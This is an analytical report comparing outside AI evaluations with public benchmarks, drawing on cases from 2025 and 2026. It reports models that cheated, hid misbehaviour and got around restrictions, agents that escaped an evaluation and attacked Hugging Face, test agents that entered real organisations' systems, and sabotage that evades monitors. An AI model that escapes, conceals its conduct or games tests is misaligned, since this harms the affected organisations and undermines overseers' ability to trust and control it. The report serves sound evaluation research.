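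In September 2026, OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the risk of unauthorised actions, according to Punto Informatico. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's own tests had prompted the decision. UK AISI published its findings on the earlier Astra model at almost the same time. These may have added to the concern, but no published evidence shows that they did. The case is evidence that a developer can find a serious problem in its own model and act on it, which makes internal tests a demanding baseline for third-party evaluators.

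### Harm that testers missed or caused

METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol described cheating, concealment of misbehaviour and attempts to get around restrictions, some of which OpenAI had disclosed to METR. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these problems, because this suggested the company would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in July, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had escaped from an internal evaluation. METR and other outsiders investigated only afterwards. METR was probably too reassured by OpenAI's monitoring, because Hugging Face went public before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. The attack does not refute METR's argument, which concerned broader tendencies than a single escape. METR had also warned that a pre-release test can't establish whether models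 are learning to evade monitoring, since that requires deep access to internal systems.

In the invented test, the attack would count as a problem that both methods missed. METR saw related warning signs, but no outside evaluator or public benchmark is known to have predicted the attack. The attack did change decisions, however. KPBS links the expansion of outside evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI to the series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly.

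Evaluations can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Help Net Security reported in September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in this way. A buyer should weigh such damage, along with the fee and the developer's staff time, against the evaluation's benefits.

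Anthropic then searched its transcripts for further cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The result is also weaker evidence if Anthropic designed the search with those four incidents in mind.

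### Checking a developer's figure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI ran the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. This result gave buyers a better idea of what the product could do, though it didn't reveal a fault in o3. Few others could have checked OpenAI's figure, because most of the problems were private.

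OpenAI did not necessarily misreport its result. The o3 it released was a different version from the one it had previewed. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger scaffold or a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290.

The change of problems explains at most about 6 of the 15 percentage points in the gap, assuming the larger set includes the original 180 problems. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set. The other 9 or more points must come from the model version, the setup or luck, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

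Setup alone can produce large differences in scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, varied by 23 points depending on how the tester's software connected to the model. On GPQA-Diamond, however, Epoch AI found that developers' scores matched independent runs. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on the medical test HealthBench after finding a configuration error.

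### The cases side by side

| Case | Finding | Fair baseline | Would the baseline have shown it? | Who confirmed it | Decision that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Frequent cheating | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Not from the score; perhaps from transcripts | OpenAI; UK AISI on other tasks | None reported |
| METR's code review, March 2026 | About half of passing patches not fit to merge | SWE-bench Verified | No | Four maintainers, who also rejected a third of human patches | None reported |
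| UK AISI's incident, August 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Public cyber test with the same access | Not from the score | GitHub, for some actions | UK AISI's own test controls |
| UK AISI's simulation, September 2026 | Out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs | Agentic Misalignment | Unknown | No outside confirmation reported | None reported |
| UK AISI's hardened network, December 2026 | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run | ExploitBench | Partly, but Astra had already scored 100% | Irregular and OpenAI found a similar jump on other tests | Official advice to British organisations |
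| Review of gpt-oss testing, 2025 | Weaknesses in the method | A reader of the published paper | Perhaps, but too late | OpenAI | The testing method |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Risk of unauthorised actions, found internally | Agentic Misalignment | Unknown | OpenAI | Launch suspended |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Agents escaped and attacked a company | Any benchmark run beforehand | None is known to have done so | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators | More outside evaluation |
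| Anthropic's partner-built tests, 2026 | Models entered real organisations' systems | None, since the test setup was at fault | No | Anthropic | Anthropic searched past transcripts |
| Epoch AI on o3, 2025 | About 10%, against a claim of over 25% | FrontierMath itself | Yes, for anyone with the problems | OpenAI's different version and setup explain at least part | None reported |

METR's code review is the clearest evidence of problems that a public test missed, because the test and the reviewers judged the same work. METR's report on cheating and UK AISI's August incident also suggest that third-party evaluators detect more, but mainly in comparison with someone who looks only at the score. In both cases, reading the records of what the model did was essential, and some of the advantage came from access.

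### What never reaches the record

These cases are a biased sample of outside evaluations. Most became public because something alarming happened or because a result was unusual enough to write up. When an evaluator finds only what a benchmark had already shown, it has little reason to publish, and the developer has little reason to ask it to.

Developers can also keep unwelcome results out of view. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it changed no conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information. It therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. KPBS adds that no standard governs what evaluators' reports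 must include, and that developers' summaries often give little detail about how testers reached their results.

The published record understates what evaluators find if developers suppress damaging reports, but it exaggerates how often evaluators find anything new if uneventful evaluations go unpublished. As an example of the second effect, suppose that 20 of 100 evaluations find a problem that a benchmark missed, and that evaluators publish 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. Ten of the 14 published reports (71%) would then describe such a problem, although only 20% of all the evaluations found one.

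Some published results are uneventful, particularly those from government institutes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. AISI cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. In a joint assessment, AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability.

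The rarest reports are of problems that a public benchmark caught and an outside evaluator missed. In the invented test, the evaluator missed four such problems, which reduced its lead from 28 points to 20. Evaluators have no reason to publicise their misses, and developers have no need to if they already know about the flaw from the benchmark. The published cases can therefore show that evaluators sometimes find problems that benchmarks miss, but they can't be used to calculate a net difference.
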